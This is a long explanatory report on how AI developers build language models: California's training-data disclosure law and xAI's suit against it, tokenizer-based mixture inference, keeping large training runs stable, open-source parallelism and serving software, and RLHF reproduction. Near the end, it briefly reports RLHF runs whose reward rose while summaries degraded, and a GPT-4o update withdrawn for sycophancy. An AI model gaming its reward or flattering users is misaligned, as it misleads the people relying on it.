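California's AB 2013, now *Civil Code section 3111*, has required AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or synthetic material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of a few general paragraphs that give the size as "trillions of tokens" and name no dataset. The law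 firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other companies to base their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so short summaries may become normal unless California demands more.

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the California law. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It also argued that the law violates its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) explains that the court thought datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's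 Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not ruled by 28 November.

xAI told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect, as Popular AI reports. That is plausible for a detailed list. It is much less plausible for a summary like OpenAI's, from which a rival would learn almost nothing it could use. Microsoft's voluntary table is more useful to a competitor than either OpenAI summary. A broad ruling for xAI could matter more for other laws, since it might weaken disclosure requirements that have nothing to do with training data, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns.

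### Estimating a mixture from a tokenizer

Outsiders can recover some of what developers withhold. Researchers can sometimes extract training text from a released model's weights, and *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) found that a tokenizer can reveal the proportions of a data mixture. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. The software starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, and merges it into a new token. It then recounts and repeats, usually tens of thousands of times. Developers often publish the merges in order because running the tokenizer requires them.

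Each merge is evidence about the mixture. Let $w_i$ be the share of category $i$, such as English or code, and let $c_i(p)$ be how often pair $p$ occurs in a sample of that category. If the software merged pair $p$ at some step, then for every other pair $q$ available at that step,

$$\sum_i w_i\,c_i(p) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\,c_i(q)$$

Suppose "th" makes up 20 of every 1,000 character pairs in English and 2 in code, while a double space makes up 1 in English and 30 in code. If the tokenizer merged the double space first, the share of code in its training data, $x$, must satisfy $30x + (1-x) \ge 2x + 20(1-x)$, so $x$ is at least 40 per cent. Thousands of further merges narrow the range.

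Hayase and colleagues recovered the proportions with high precision on tokenizers with known data mixtures. They then estimated that text in languages other than English made up 39 per cent of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 47 per cent for Mistral NeMo's. They also estimated that code made up about 60 per cent of the data for the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers.

These figures describe the text that trained the tokenizer, which may differ from the text that trained the model. Microsoft AI is an extreme case, because it used the tokenizer OpenAI had made for GPT-4o. Applying the method to Microsoft's model would suggest that 39 per cent of its data was not in English, but the mixture contained only 1.6 per cent general multilingual text, plus an unknown amount in other categories. The method also can't identify individual datasets or show how often they were repeated in training.

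### Withheld or tacit?

Most of a data recipe is undisclosed rather than tacit. It consists of code, thresholds, trained classifiers and a list of mixture weights that a developer could publish or an employee could copy. Hugging Face published much of this for FineWeb, and Microsoft AI described more of its pipeline than its competitors usually do. A leak of a frontier developer's data recipe would probably help a well-funded rival a lot, but a rival with less money would still have to crawl the web, convert PDFs and sign agreements with publishers.

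Judging data quality is partly tacit. Microsoft AI says that differences in quality between extraction methods can be subtle, and its staff read samples by hand to find problems, check the filters and label examples. Once someone had noticed, for instance, that ordinary web filters reject too many pages with equations and numbers, an engineer could codify that knowledge in a better filter. The 2,000 labels for programming pages likewise turned people's judgement into instructions for a language model, and Hugging Face used Llama 3 to do the grading for FineWeb-Edu.

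A grader that judged each page separately would probably have approved the two repetitive STEM sources, because their content was good. The fault was in the collection as a whole, and it became clear only when the company trained a large model. Experience of such failures helps a team decide what to check next time, but it doesn't provide a full answer. Microsoft AI still considers it an open problem to identify which measurements during pretraining best predict the finished model's performance.

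## Keeping a large training run stable

After choosing a recipe and a data mixture, a developer has to keep one program running for weeks on thousands of chips. The chips exchange results at every step, so one broken chip usually stops the whole job. Other faults let the job continue but slow it down or damage the model. Engineers have written about these problems fairly openly, and a few teams have released the logbooks they kept during training.

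### Chips that fail

Meta trained OPT-175B, an attempt to match GPT-3, in late 2021 on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to continue training. They replaced more than 100 machines in all, and estimated from this that the job had also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

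Meta released its on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. In *OPT-175B*, the supercomputing specialist Lockwood estimated from the total compute that the run made progress only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. The true share may be higher, because the estimate assumes the chips always ran at the best speed Meta reported.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model needed 16,384 newer chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. Lockwood reproduces the breakdown:

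| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance | 32 |
| Other GPU faults | 42 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 |
| Everything else | 30 |

By these counts, GPU faults of all kinds caused 64 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. Meta's report gives 58.7 per cent, apparently because it lists the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1 per cent of the total instead of 35 per cent.

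The individual chips were fairly reliable. One unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours across 16,384 chips is about one per chip every six years. But the expected time between interruptions shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, so at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

A developer therefore has to decide how often to save a checkpoint. If each save stops training for time $s$, the interval between saves is $t$, and failures come every $M$ hours on average, then

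$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{s}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average come halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2sM}$. With a failure every three hours and a one-minute pause per save, the developer should save about every 19 minutes and will lose about 10.5 per cent of the time. If the pause is only six seconds, the best interval is 6 minutes and the loss falls to 3.3 per cent. Neither figure includes the time needed to restart.

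Microsoft AI cut the time needed to save a checkpoint by more than a factor of ten. Its software copies the model into ordinary memory, then lets training continue while a separate process writes the copy to storage. The company also used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, holding the others in reserve so that it could restart quickly. Smaller teams also keep spare hardware. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week and a reserve of four machines alongside the 60 in use. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that engineers had to resubmit the job by hand after every failure, and recommends using a standard feature of the scheduling software to queue the next job in advance.

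Software now does much of what the OPT engineers did by hand, which is the last of the four routes Collins listed for getting past tacit knowledge. According to Club386's *Nvidia H100 caused problems during Meta’s Llama AI training*, only three of the Llama 3 interruptions needed significant manual work, on a cluster more than 16 times the size of OPT's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 chips that spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips per Llama 3 server.

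### Chips that give wrong answers

A faulty chip can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such errors. They trained the same model on each of these machines and on a healthy one, using software that performs every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between the two had to come from the fault.

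Error rates varied widely between machines. In the first test, three machines made no errors. On the worst, nearly 3 per cent of the attention layers' outputs were wrong, while on another the figure was less than one in a billion. Errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values differed from the right ones by a factor of more than 100. Even in the worst case, though, the error in the overall gradient was about 5 per cent of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the loss on the faulty machines was much the same as on the healthy ones, although the weights gradually drifted apart. Fine-tuning was riskier, and on some machines the loss spiked and the model was ruined.

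An engineer who watches only the loss could therefore miss most of these errors. ByteRobust, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradient, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that the fault has already affected training by the time such a jump appears. Google estimated that one of these errors occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, and Meta attributed six interruptions to them while training Llama 3, but both figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

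It is safer to catch bad machines before they join the run. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study had each machine train a small model and compared the output with a known correct answer. Some of the 15 machines had passed such checks when new and began to fail only after use. Microsoft AI also tests individual machines, then whole racks, and sometimes the connections between racks. A repaired machine has to pass the tests again before it returns. The company left several racks out of its large runs because they had fewer than 16 healthy machines.

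### Runs that slow down

Storage can hold up a run even when every chip works. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens using 384 chips, and at one point the training speed collapsed. jianyuh (2025), in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, says the team traced the problem to its network storage, which was evicting data. Storage systems evict data to free up space and then have to fetch it again. Thousands of chips requesting the same file after a restart can also overload the server that holds it. To avoid this, Microsoft AI's software reads the file once and passes it from chip to chip over the faster training network.

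Microsoft AI treats a slowdown as an incident even if the job is still running. It tracks goodput, the time a run would take under ideal conditions divided by the time it actually takes. Its main pretraining run, on 8,192 chips, had a goodput of 90.0 per cent and lost 51 hours, which implies it took about three weeks. The run lost 18 of those hours to running below normal speed, 14 to periods with no training steps, and 6.5 to repeating steps after a failure. (The company gives the last figure as 15 per cent of the lost time, but it is 13 per cent.) Checkpoints, network trouble, memory pressure and failing hardware caused the slow running. The 90 per cent may not be comparable with the figures for other runs, whose developers may have counted only stoppages.

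### Loss spikes

Sometimes the loss rises suddenly during training. It may recover by itself, or it may keep rising until the model is useless, which engineers call divergence. When this happened to OPT, Meta's team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Choosing the checkpoint was difficult, because going back too little would repeat the failure and going back too far would waste work.

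The team found two warning signs. The signals in the model's last layer grew sharply, and a scaling factor used in training tended to collapse to zero around the time of a divergence. OPT needed this factor because it used FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds very small numbers to zero. The software multiplied the loss by the factor before computing the gradients, divided the gradients by it afterwards, and lowered it if a gradient grew too large for the format. The engineers learned to restart from points where the factor was still at least 1 and where the last layer's signals would shrink afterwards.

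The team tried other remedies during the run. Lowering the maximum size of a gradient from 1.0 to 0.3 helped early on. Resetting the scaling factor cured some divergences but not others. The team also tried a simpler optimiser, but training soon stopped making progress, so they switched back. Before the main run, they had already dropped parts of a public dataset because those parts seemed to cause gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

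Microsoft AI's run in 2026 was much more stable. Over 30 trillion tokens, the loss spiked several times early on and recovered quickly each time. The company did not skip any batches of data or change any settings partway through. It found that the spikes mostly affected code and coincided with moments when the router sent too many tokens to a few experts.

Better number formats probably helped keep the run stable. Microsoft AI mostly used BF16, which covers a much wider range than FP16 and so doesn't normally need the scaling factor that caused problems in OPT's training. It used 8-bit numbers for many multiplications, with a scale based on the largest values of the previous 1,024 steps, and kept 32-bit numbers for sensitive parts such as the router's scores and the optimiser. It also normalised the inputs to the attention scores, a published way to stop those scores growing too large. An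 outsider can copy all of this, but Microsoft AI did not test how much each measure contributed. Its engineers also had recent experience of a run this long, having trained a 23-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens.

Some teams give up a possible improvement to avoid instability. Hugging Face found that two newer optimisers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached a lower loss than the usual AdamW in small tests. According to jianyuh, Hugging Face still chose AdamW because the other two tended to diverge at 3 billion parameters.

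### Replaying a run exactly

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order parallel computations finish, so two healthy runs with identical settings slowly diverge.

Microsoft AI removed this variation. With the same arrangement of chips, settings and software, its pretraining produces a bit-for-bit identical model every time. The company fixed the order of the data and of every sum, made the router break ties consistently, and saved the state of the random-number generators in each checkpoint. It also turned off a network feature that speeds up sums across chips. It says that it accepted slower training in return, but doesn't say how much slower overall. Attention was one of the slow parts because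 the software the company first used for it ran poorly on its chips in reproducible mode. Its engineers wrote a replacement that made each training step 1.06 times as fast, and a later switch to newer software sped up each step by another factor of 1.14.

Reproducibility makes many faults much easier to diagnose. When an engineer reruns a suspicious step and gets a slightly different loss, they normally have to judge whether the difference is ordinary rounding or a sign of a bad chip. If training is reproducible, any difference indicates a fault. A spike that recurs exactly on other chips comes from the data, the settings or the code, while one that disappears points to the original hardware. Lockwood reports in *Silent data corruption* that Google used such replays for Gemini.

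Microsoft AI makes this comparison after restarts, checking the loss on repeated steps against the earlier record. It also keeps a set of reference models and checks whether software changes alter their loss, gradients or weights. An engineer can use these tests to detect a fault they have never seen before, but the tests can't show whether the original behaviour was right. They would have missed the load-balancing flaw that Qiu and colleagues found in open training software, because the flaw would have produced the same result each time. Some software upgrades also change the rounding, so someone still has to decide whether a mismatch was expected.

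### Reka's clusters

Yi Tay trained language models at Google before he co-founded Reka, a start-up. His 2024 account, *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, shows what experienced researchers leave behind when they move to a new company. Tay writes that Reka rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Clusters with the same H100 chips ranged from passable to unusable, though he had expected the choice of chip to matter most. Some clusters failed every few hours because of bad cables or broken GPUs. Quality varied even between clusters from the same provider, and Reka could rarely tell in advance what it would get, which Tay called a "hardware lottery".

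Other clusters had more stable machines but such poor file systems that saving a checkpoint could time out. On some, training slowed sharply when a colleague began copying a large amount of data. Providers could deliver months late, and some accidentally deleted checkpoints. Some gave polite support, others gave useless support, and some blamed Reka for every fault. Because chips were scarce, Reka also had to spread its work over several sites and copy terabytes of data between them. The team built its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system.

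Tay had seen little of this at Google, where he or a colleague once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month and the job never failed. He wasn't sure whether Google's own chips, called TPUs, were more reliable or whether its hardware team had shielded him from the failures. He thought the competence of the team running the machines probably mattered more than the chip. If so, Tay could take his own skill in training models to Reka, but he had to leave behind something close to what Collins called collective tacit knowledge, held by Google's hardware team.

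Tay also had to leave Google's code behind. He preferred its training libraries, but they had little support outside the company and would have been hard to use for colleagues who had never worked there. Reka chose PyTorch, which most of the team knew. Tay spent his first months struggling with everyday tools such as Git and Docker, and was surprised to find that some code from outside Google needed a separate converter to change how it split a model across chips.

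Reka could not afford the systematic scaling experiments that large companies run, so it relied on what Tay called "Yolo" runs, changing many settings at once and trusting its intuition. After a very small number of short test runs, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model and the 21-billion-parameter Reka Flash. Tay says that Reka matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year, and credits the team's earlier experience with narrowing the search for good settings. This is good evidence that experience can replace some compute, but it comes from one founder whose approach worked, and teams with similar experience and worse luck have less reason to write about theirs.

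Meta's own figures also suggest that cluster quality matters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3 on about 16,000. If only the number of chips mattered, the smaller job would have averaged about 42 hours between failures.

### What a logbook can teach

ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a guide that lists public training logbooks, calls them one of the best sources for learning to handle instability. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes ordinary reports for showing only what worked. They omit the "2 a.m. dataloader debugging sessions", the loss spikes and subtle bugs like the one in Hugging Face's own run, which was in the code that split the model's layers across chips.

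Newcomers can now learn the general lessons by reading. They can read that a run needs spare machines, frequent checkpoints, automatic restarts and tests for bad hardware, and they can get software for much of this. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course based on runs on the laboratory's own supercomputers, teaches these subjects to people who know large computers but may never have trained a language model.

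Specific lessons go out of date more quickly. An engineer who learned from OPT to watch the scaling factor has less use for that skill when training in BF16, and each new chip brings unfamiliar faults. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes several from the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on NVIDIA's recent B200 chips. Some of the software did not yet support the chips properly, and the gradients became unstable when the team processed too many tokens together. On a related generation of chips, Microsoft AI found that restarted jobs could crash repeatedly because the GPUs were still holding memory from the previous run. Clearing the operating system's caches fixed the problem, a step that other teams could easily copy but would struggle to work out themselves.

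A logbook also records the cause of a fault along with its symptoms, while an engineer in the middle of a run sees only the symptoms. A slow run could be caused by storage, the network, a hot chip or a bug. Meta (2025) warns that engineers can blame the wrong component for a network failure, and that GPUs provide limited information about their own condition. In the later job on 32,000 chips, automation handled many of the failures, but numerical errors caused 37 interruptions and often needed manual investigation. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. Leaving a cluster the size of Microsoft AI's idle for one day of such an investigation would waste almost 200,000 chip-hours, so an engineer who recognises the fault sooner can save a lot of compute.

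## Open-source training and serving software

Software can let people use know-how they don't have. An engineer can spread a model over hundreds of chips by changing a few settings in a free program, without being able to explain how the program does it. Such a program is like the turnkey device on Collins's list, except that users can also read and change its code. Developers can now get much of what they need for a large training run from such programs, but a developer using a new architecture or new chips usually has to write some of the software itself.

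### Splitting a model across chips

If a model is too big for one chip, its developer can divide each layer among several, which engineers call tensor parallelism. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, worked out a simple way to do this at NVIDIA. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a function $f$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $B$. If each chip calculates only part of every sum in $XA$, the chips have to add their parts together before applying $f$. Suppose $f$ turns negative numbers into zero and the two parts are 3 and −2. The right answer is $f(1) = 1$, but applying $f$ to each part first gives 3. (Megatron's function is smoother but causes the same problem.)

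Shoeybi and colleagues avoided this by splitting $A$ by columns, so that each chip produces finished values for half of the numbers, and splitting $B$ by rows to match:

$$f(XA)\,B = f(XA_1)\,B_1 + f(XA_2)\,B_2$$

Each chip computes one term of a sum, and the chips communicate only to add the terms. Attention already consists of parallel calculations called heads, so each chip takes some of them. A Transformer layer then needs two exchanges between chips in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which a programmer can add to ordinary PyTorch code in a few lines. With an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 chips, each chip ran at 76 per cent of the speed that one chip reached alone on a smaller model.

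These exchanges delay the calculation, so the method works best among chips with very fast connections. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al., 2019) reports that chips running a 40-billion-parameter model with Megatron across two machines achieved less than 5 per cent of their rated speed.

Rajbhandari and colleagues, at Microsoft, started from data parallelism, where every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. With Adam and 16-bit training, each parameter takes up 16 bytes. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the optimiser takes 12, for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs 24 gigabytes, although its weights alone fill only 3. Since all the chips store the same thing, ZeRO gives each chip a share to look after instead. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips,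 the savings are:

| What the chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB |
| Optimiser data (ZeRO-1) | 31.4 GB |
| Optimiser data and gradients (ZeRO-2) | 16.6 GB |
| Optimiser data, gradients and weights (ZeRO-3) | 1.9 GB |

The first two steps need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, while the third needs about 50 per cent more. Microsoft released the method in a library called DeepSpeed. Rajbhandari and colleagues used only the first two steps and some other memory savings to train 13-billion-parameter models without splitting any layers, compared with 1.4 billion before. For a 100-billion-parameter model, they combined ZeRO with Megatron's method and reported more than ten times the speed of earlier software.

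Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) brought the third step into PyTorch. According to PyTorch's announcement, the code borrowed heavily from FairScale, an earlier library. Just before a group of layers runs, the chips send one another their shares of its weights, and each chip deletes the weights it received after doing its calculation. On the backward pass, the chips gather the weights again, add up the gradients, and keep only their own shares. In *PyTorch FSDP*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023) wrote that the ability to train large models had remained "confined to a small group of advanced users and industry leaders". They trained a 175-billion-parameter model on up to 512 chips at about 55 to 60 per cent of the chips' rated speed.

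A user of FSDP still needs some judgement. One setting, which limits how far ahead the software may gather weights, made one model up to five times as fast and another about 5 per cent slower. It helps only when the chip is losing time reorganising its memory, which a user can check with a counter that Zhao, Gu and colleagues name. They also warn of a fault that is harder to notice. FSDP splits weights without regard to matrix boundaries, so an optimiser that needs a whole matrix can give wrong results. Adam is safe because it treats each weight separately, but Muon, one of the newer optimisers that Hugging Face tested, works on whole matrices. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* also warns that code for the original FSDP won't run on its replacement, FSDP2.

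Large runs usually combine several of these methods. *TorchTitan* (2024) describes a PyTorch system from Meta that combines them and includes tested settings for Llama 3.1 models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. A newcomer training a similar model on similar chips can start from those settings, which previously might have taken months of trials to find.

### Serving many requests at once

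Serving software stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation in memory called the key-value cache. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, found that earlier systems used only 20 to 38 per cent of this memory for actual tokens. Those systems stored each request in one unbroken stretch of memory and reserved room for the longest possible answer, because the answer's length can't be known in advance.

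For example, a 13-billion-parameter model on a 40-gigabyte chip leaves about 12 gigabytes for the cache. Each token takes 800 kilobytes, so a request with the maximum of 2,048 tokens takes about 1.6 gigabytes. A system that reserves the maximum space for each request can handle seven requests at a time, even if each one stops after 300 tokens.

Kwon and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, borrowed a solution from operating systems. Their program, vLLM, divides the cache into small blocks of equal size, assigns them as an answer grows, and tracks each request's blocks in a table. With blocks of 16 tokens, a 300-token request fills 19 blocks and wastes room for only four tokens, so about 49 such requests fit. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks. In the team's tests with more varied requests, vLLM had two to four times the throughput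 of earlier systems, with no increase in delay.

The drawback of paging is that the attention calculation has to collect its data from scattered blocks. Somebody has to rewrite each kernel, the small GPU program that runs this calculation, to support that. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that vLLM's own kernel was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, a public kernel that doesn't need paging. FlashAttention-2's paged version was up to 37 per cent slower than its ordinary one when processing prompts. Its successor, FlashAttention-3, did not support paging when it came out. Prabhu and colleagues were proposing an alternative to paging, so they had a reason to look for its faults. But a user who wanted both paging and the fastest new kernel had to wait for someone to combine them, or know how to do it.

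Reinforcement learning needs training and serving software to work together. Public frameworks for this include verl, OpenRLHF and Hugging Face's TRL. *HybridFlow* (2024), the paper behind verl, describes how to rearrange a model's weights between generating and training without keeping a second copy in memory. It reports speed-ups of 1.53 to 20.57 times over earlier systems, so the benefit a new user can expect depends heavily on the model, the cluster and the software being replaced.

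### DeepSeek's internal code

Most of these projects began as research or as general-purpose tools. In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek released part of the software behind its own online service. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) calls the code "documented, deployed, and battle-tested in production". Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) lists five releases:

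| Release | Purpose |
|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Runs DeepSeek's own type of attention when generating text |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts, and back |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers |
| Optimized Parallelism Strategies | Schedules work and balances load across chips |
| Fire-Flyer File System (3FS) | Supplies data quickly to many machines |

Some of this code was useful mainly to developers with similar systems. DeepSeek wrote FlashMLA for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek announces open source initiative and revealed FlashMLA model* (2025) reports. Microsoft AI trained on the next generation of chips and used a different type of attention, so FlashMLA would have been little help. The company did adopt DeepEP and DeepSeek's load balancer for generating text during reinforcement learning.

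Microsoft AI altered its model to suit DeepEP, which requires the list of numbers it sends for each token to have a length divisible by 512. The scaling ladder gave a length of 3,328, which is six and a half times 512, so the company used 3,072 instead. Someone who saw only the final model might look for a deeper reason for that length.

### Microsoft AI's own framework

Microsoft AI wrote its training framework from scratch on top of PyTorch, even though free frameworks were available. It calls the framework YOLO, for "You Only Launch Once", and says it drew on experience with Megatron-Core (the current form of Megatron), DeepSpeed and TorchTitan. YOLO reimplements all three ZeRO steps and Megatron's column and row splits. The company therefore used methods from the public projects but wanted control of the code, partly to make runs exactly reproducible and to change the software whenever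 the model changed.

Microsoft AI made a similar choice for reinforcement learning. It wanted to train on several thousand chips, with text generation continuing while the model learned, and decided that the available public frameworks could not support this. It wrote its own framework, Rocket, to coordinate the work, but used a public program, SGLang, to generate the text because it had the needed features and was improving quickly. In the largest job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips were generating text, so most of the hardware was running the company's adapted version of SGLang.

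Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) gives an idea of how much the engineering matters:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{F}{t \times n \times S}$$

$F$ is the arithmetic required for one training step, $t$ is how long the step takes, $n$ is the number of chips and $S$ is the rated speed of each chip. Microsoft AI uses $S = 2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second and leaves out arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory. By the six-FLOP rule, its main pretraining run needed about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If nothing breaks, the run would take 8,192 chips about 18 days at 20 per cent utilisation and 22 days at 16 per cent.

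Microsoft AI tracked utilisation through four versions of its model on the same type of chip. The first figure for each version comes from running the new design on the previous version's software:

| Version | Main change | MFU at first | MFU after new optimisations | Efficiency gain over version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | New type of chip | 18% | 22% | 1.00 |
| 3 | No cap on tokens per expert | 22% | 22% | 1.40 |
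| 4 | More experts, LatentMoE, twice as many chips | 16% | 20% | 1.69 |
| 5 | 35 billion active parameters instead of 23 billion | 18% | 20% | 1.69 |

Keeping utilisation at 20 per cent or above took more than twenty optimisations. In version 2, four of them sped up each step by factors of 1.10, 1.06, 1.03 and 1.03, which together account for the whole rise from 18 to 22 per cent.

One of the smaller gains came from the code that prepares tokens for their experts. PyTorch's version used only about 10 per cent of the speed at which the chip can read and write memory. The engineers raised this to about 80 per cent by writing a new kernel in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. If this made the code eight times as fast but the whole step only 1.03 times as fast, the original code must have taken about 3 per cent of the step's time. Somebody had to find this code by profiling, which means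 measuring where the time goes, and then know how to write a better kernel.

The engineers also had to choose between ZeRO's steps. Version 5 was so large that they at first divided the weights among the chips, as well as the gradients and optimiser data. But gathering the weights on the way back through the model took so long that it held up the calculation. The engineers then moved some intermediate results into the machines' ordinary memory, copying them while the chips were busy with other work. This freed enough space to go back to ZeRO-2, and utilisation recovered to about 20 per cent. ZeRO's inventors had published how much extra communication dividing the weights required in 2019, but the best choice still depended on the model, the network and whatever else was in memory.

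Version 4 gives a rough idea of what an outsider would lose by copying a design without the matching software. Version 2's design needed 1.69 times as much arithmetic to reach the same loss. Without the new optimisations, version 4 would have run at 16 per cent utilisation, compared with version 2's 22 per cent, and its advantage per chip-hour would have been about 1.23 times. With them, the advantage was about 1.54 times. Some of the drop to 16 per cent may have come from doubling the number of chips, which a smaller developer would avoid.

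Utilisation isn't a good measure of skill across different systems. Meta achieved 55 to 60 per cent with FSDP, compared with Microsoft AI's 20 per cent, but it used older chips and a model that uses every parameter for every token. Microsoft AI's mixture-of-experts model has to move more data for each calculation. Meta's figure may also include repeated arithmetic, which Microsoft AI excluded from its own, and Microsoft AI chose slower, reproducible methods for some calculations.

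### How quickly public software catches up

Public software can overtake in-house work. Microsoft AI wrote an attention kernel for its reproducible runs but used it for only a couple of model generations before switching to FlashAttention-4, a faster public kernel that had not been available at the start. An outsider without kernel programmers could have waited for FlashAttention-4, but would have trained more slowly in the meantime.

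Public frameworks therefore tend to work best with chips and architectures from about a year ago. Exceptions occur when the same company designs the architecture and maintains the framework, as NVIDIA did with LatentMoE and Megatron. But a user who combines LatentMoE with an unusual attention layout or number format may still run into slow code that nobody has had a reason to fix.

Companies fund much of this software, and their interests affect which users it suits. NVIDIA sells more chips if Megatron makes large clusters easier to use. Microsoft rents out computing, so it gains when DeepSpeed lets more customers train large models. Meta trains its own models with PyTorch, and presumably benefits when outsiders find bugs or learn its tools before it hires them. ByteDance and Hong Kong's public research council helped fund the research behind verl. DeepSeek wrote that "every line shared becomes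 collective momentum that accelerates the journey", though releasing its code also brought it publicity.

Developers that can't use NVIDIA's chips probably get less from the public frameworks. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) compares FSDP2 with a new framework on 16 of Huawei's Ascend processors. FSDP2 moved data between processors at 51 gigabytes per second when the data was poorly aligned in memory and at 102 when it was well aligned. The new framework almost entirely avoided the slow transfers. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, and the two frameworks differed in a few settings, including how far ahead they fetched weights. Independent tests against the best in-house systems are harder to arrange because closed developers rarely let outsiders run their training software.

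## Preference tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining

In pretraining, the right answer is the next token in the text. After pretraining, a developer has to decide what counts as a good answer and find a way to score it. The training objectives for this stage, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), are mostly public. Producing scores worth training on and keeping the training from breaking down are harder.

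### Reproducing an early result

In 2020, OpenAI used human comparisons of summaries to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce that result with models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They had OpenAI's data and code, and they chose summaries because short texts are easier to judge than general answers. They still needed to document 25 implementation details. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, their best model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time.

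Many programmers use the same marker for the end of an answer and for padding, the filler that makes every text in a batch the same length. Training ignores padding, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. It often keeps writing after the summary is finished. There is also a typing error in OpenAI's paper, which gives the scale of some initial weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the model's width. The code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is about 45 times larger for a model 2,000 numbers wide.

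The human labels were harder to understand. They came in numbered batches with little documentation. The smallest reward model agreed with the annotators 77 per cent of the time in one batch but 51 per cent in another, which is close to chance. The batches may differ in their summaries, their annotators, or the instructions given to the annotators, but an outsider can't tell which, even with the complete dataset.

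Engineers also have to decide when to stop training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, two of the runs with the smallest model earned higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The summaries had begun to run words together without spaces. An engineer who watched only the reward would have kept training. Both models had drifted unusually far from their starting point, which was a warning sign, but the paper gives no rule for how much drift is too much.

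Even experienced developers can misjudge preference tuning. In April 2025 OpenAI, one of the companies with the most experience in preference tuning, withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them.

### Combining rewards and skills

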